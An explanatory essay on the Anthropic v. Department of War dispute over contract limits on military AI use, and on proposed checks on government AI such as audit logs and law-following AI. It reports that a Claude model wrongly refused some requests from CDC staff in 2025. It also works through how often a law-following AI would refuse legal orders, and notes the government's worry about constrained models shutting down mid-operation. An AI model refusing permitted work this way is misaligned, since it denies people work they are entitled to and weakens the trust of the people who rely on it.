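*Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026) concerned an American AI company's attempt to restrict what the military could do with its product. (The Trump administration calls the Defense Department the Department of War.) The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's AI model, Claude, since 2024. The department's terms of use prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In fall 2025 the department asked Anthropic to allow all lawful uses instead. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then ordered officials to put a clause allowing this in every AI contract, and on February 24, 2026, he gave Anthropic three days to accept it.

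Anthropic's chief executive refused to drop the two restrictions, and *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) gives a different reason for each. Amodei thought fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical for national defense, but that current AI was too unreliable and would endanger soldiers and civilians. He added that, without proper oversight, such weapons could not be relied on to match the judgment of professional troops. He considered mass surveillance of Americans, by contrast, incompatible with democratic values. The government can legally buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine these into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

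He therefore objected to autonomous weapons mainly because of the risk of error, and to surveillance mainly because of its aims. A more reliable model would weaken the case against the weapons but make the surveillance more intrusive.

President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) called the label unprecedented, because the government had never publicly applied it to an American company. Hegseth had also threatened to use a law to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei pointed out that threatening the label implied Claude was a danger to national security, while threatening to use the law implied it was essential.

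Hegseth used two laws, so the dispute went to two courts, which reached opposite results. In August the California district court ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism, though it said the department was free to choose another supplier. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation made under the second law by two votes to one. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views. The majority had "no quarrel" with the California court's reading of the first law, but said the second defined a supply chain risk more broadly.

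Much of the argument was about whether Anthropic could interfere with military operations. Emil Michael, an under secretary of the department, wrote that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, which made him doubt that the software would keep working. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding. The California court found it undisputed that the company had no way to access the military's version of Claude once it was in use. The majority in Washington answered that the department would need new versions, which Anthropic still shaped through training. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail.

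The government's side also has a democratic argument, which is that nobody elected Anthropic. The America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in the Washington case, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public. Amodei (2026) largely accepts this, writing in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that no private company should take part in operational decisions and that his two exceptions concerned broad areas of use. A company that declines to sell a product for some purpose does not stop a government from pursuing that purpose by other means.

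The argument is weaker if the government can punish a company for declining. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same designation. She thought Congress had not meant the law to cover a supplier's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits on its product. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

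However the case ends, it suggests that a supplier's terms are a weak check on a government. The restrictions existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see what the military did with Claude. A government also needs only one capable company to agree, and the department had other suppliers. It announced a deal with OpenAI around the time that Hegseth announced the designation.

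Neither court had to decide whether the military should use AI for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Congress could decide that by passing a law, which would bind every supplier and have much more democratic legitimacy than a company's policy. Forethought thinks the dispute has already drawn Congress's attention to both subjects, and that Congress could set rules through the annual defense and intelligence bills, which it has to pass.

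### Strengthening the checks first

Forethought's proposals would in effect strengthen only some parts of the state. Its article recommends more use of AI in legislatures and courts, supported by training, custom tools and technical advisers. It also recommends more capacity for the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. These bodies rely on other agencies to make arrests, but they can expose or block abuses by those agencies.

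The order matters because AI can increase an agency's activity faster than auditors can keep up. Suppose a police agency makes 1 million decisions a year and auditors examine a random 2% of them. If officials abuse their power in 100 of those decisions, the auditors have about an 87% chance of seeing at least one case. Now suppose AI lets the agency make 10 million decisions while the auditors still examine 20,000, or 0.2%. Their chance of seeing any of the 100 abuses falls to about 18%. If the auditors also had AI and could examine 1 million decisions, they would almost certainly find several.

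Forethought wants agencies to keep comprehensive logs of how they use AI and to treat them as official records, so that auditors can examine them. AI should be easier to audit than people in some ways, because it can record its work automatically, and other AI systems can search those records for signs of abuse and alert a court or congressional committee. Forethought also wants people who work in national security to be able to report abuses to Congress.

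Logs can be misused. A complete log of whom the police searched for would help an auditor find illegal searches, but a later government could use it as a list of suspects. Storing the names separately and letting investigators see them only with a court's permission would reduce that risk.

Another proposal, called law-following AI, is to train government AI systems to obey the law as well as their instructions. These systems could then refuse some of the illegal orders that the officials they replace would have refused. Forethought lists several questions that the proposal's supporters have yet to answer, including which laws the AI should follow and how it should judge whether an action is illegal.

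Mistaken refusals are a serious practical problem. Suppose one order in 1,000 is illegal, and an AI refuses 95% of illegal orders and 1% of legal ones. Out of 100,000 orders, it would refuse 95 illegal ones and 999 legal ones, so about nine refusals in ten would be mistakes. Soldiers would soon want to turn such a system off. A smaller version of this problem occurred in 2025, when a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the main US public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. Sending doubtful orders to a human lawyer might work better, at least when there is time to wait for an answer.

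Requiring AI to follow the law also protects people only as far as the law does. An AI that obeyed every American law could still assemble the purchased records that worried Amodei, and one that obeyed German law under the Nazis could have helped with the persecution they had legalized. Forethought suggests a narrower rule, under which AI would refuse to help undermine the constitutional order, but admits that this would be hard to judge too. Leaders rarely admit to exceeding their powers, and both sides in a constitutional crisis usually claim to be defending the constitution.

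Selective strengthening has an advantage over choosing institutions by their aims, because reformers need only believe that any president might misuse power, without deciding whether the current one means well. It also suits cases when institutions keep their skills after their aims change, since an independent auditor is most valuable after a government's aims get worse. Moss similarly advised looking for a single useful team inside an organization with poor aims, though he did not single out teams that restrain the others.

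Preserving checks on government still involves a judgment about aims. Legislators can use their powers to protect corrupt allies or obstruct a good policy, and a legislature whose majority supports the leader may not want to look for abuses. Forethought is probably right to expect that a Congress controlled by the president's opponents would take more interest in oversight, but such a Congress may also exaggerate what it finds. Courts and auditors are less partisan, but they can only enforce rules that others have made.

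Ordinary citizens are the last check on government, and Forethought proposes to help them through public tracking of how agencies buy and use AI, pledges by AI researchers not to work on certain uses, and better tools for private communication. These measures would work least well for secret programs, which may be the most dangerous. Private communication tools would help dissidents more than the secret police, who have other ways to keep secrets, but the tools would also help people plan crimes.

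Funders have begun to support this work. Forethought points readers to a recent call for proposals from the Effective Institutions Project. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration*, which closed in July 2026, sought work on overseeing governments' use of AI, preventing the misuse of autonomous weapons and protecting people from mass surveillance.

### Safeguards and foreign rivals

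Safeguards can slow a democracy down while its rivals do without them. Forethought therefore prefers safeguards that do not make the government much less capable or much slower to adopt AI, because protecting a democracy from its own leaders achieves little if a foreign power defeats it. Amodei similarly argued for supplying the military with AI because he considers it vital for democracies to use it against autocratic adversaries.

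How much a safeguard hinders a government depends on when and where it applies. Keeping a log or auditing a decision afterwards causes almost no delay. Requiring two people to approve an action may add a minute, which hardly matters in a criminal investigation but could be fatal in missile defense. Some of Forethought's ideas for autonomous weapons, such as geofencing, which prevents a weapon from working in certain places, could stop a leader from using the weapons at home without making them less effective against a foreign army.

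The two restrictions in Anthropic's contract differ in the same way. A ban on mass surveillance of Americans would barely reduce the military's ability to fight another country, though it could make foreign spies in the United States somewhat harder to find. A ban on autonomous weapons could put the military at a real disadvantage once the weapons work well, if an enemy has them and reacts faster. Foreign competition is therefore a much stronger argument against restricting weapons abroad than against restricting surveillance at home.

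Any government can claim that foreign threats justify weaker checks, whether or not it is true. Leaders who want fewer checks have a reason to exaggerate these threats, and much of the evidence about them is secret. A legislature with its own experts and access to classified information could test the claim before giving up a safeguard.
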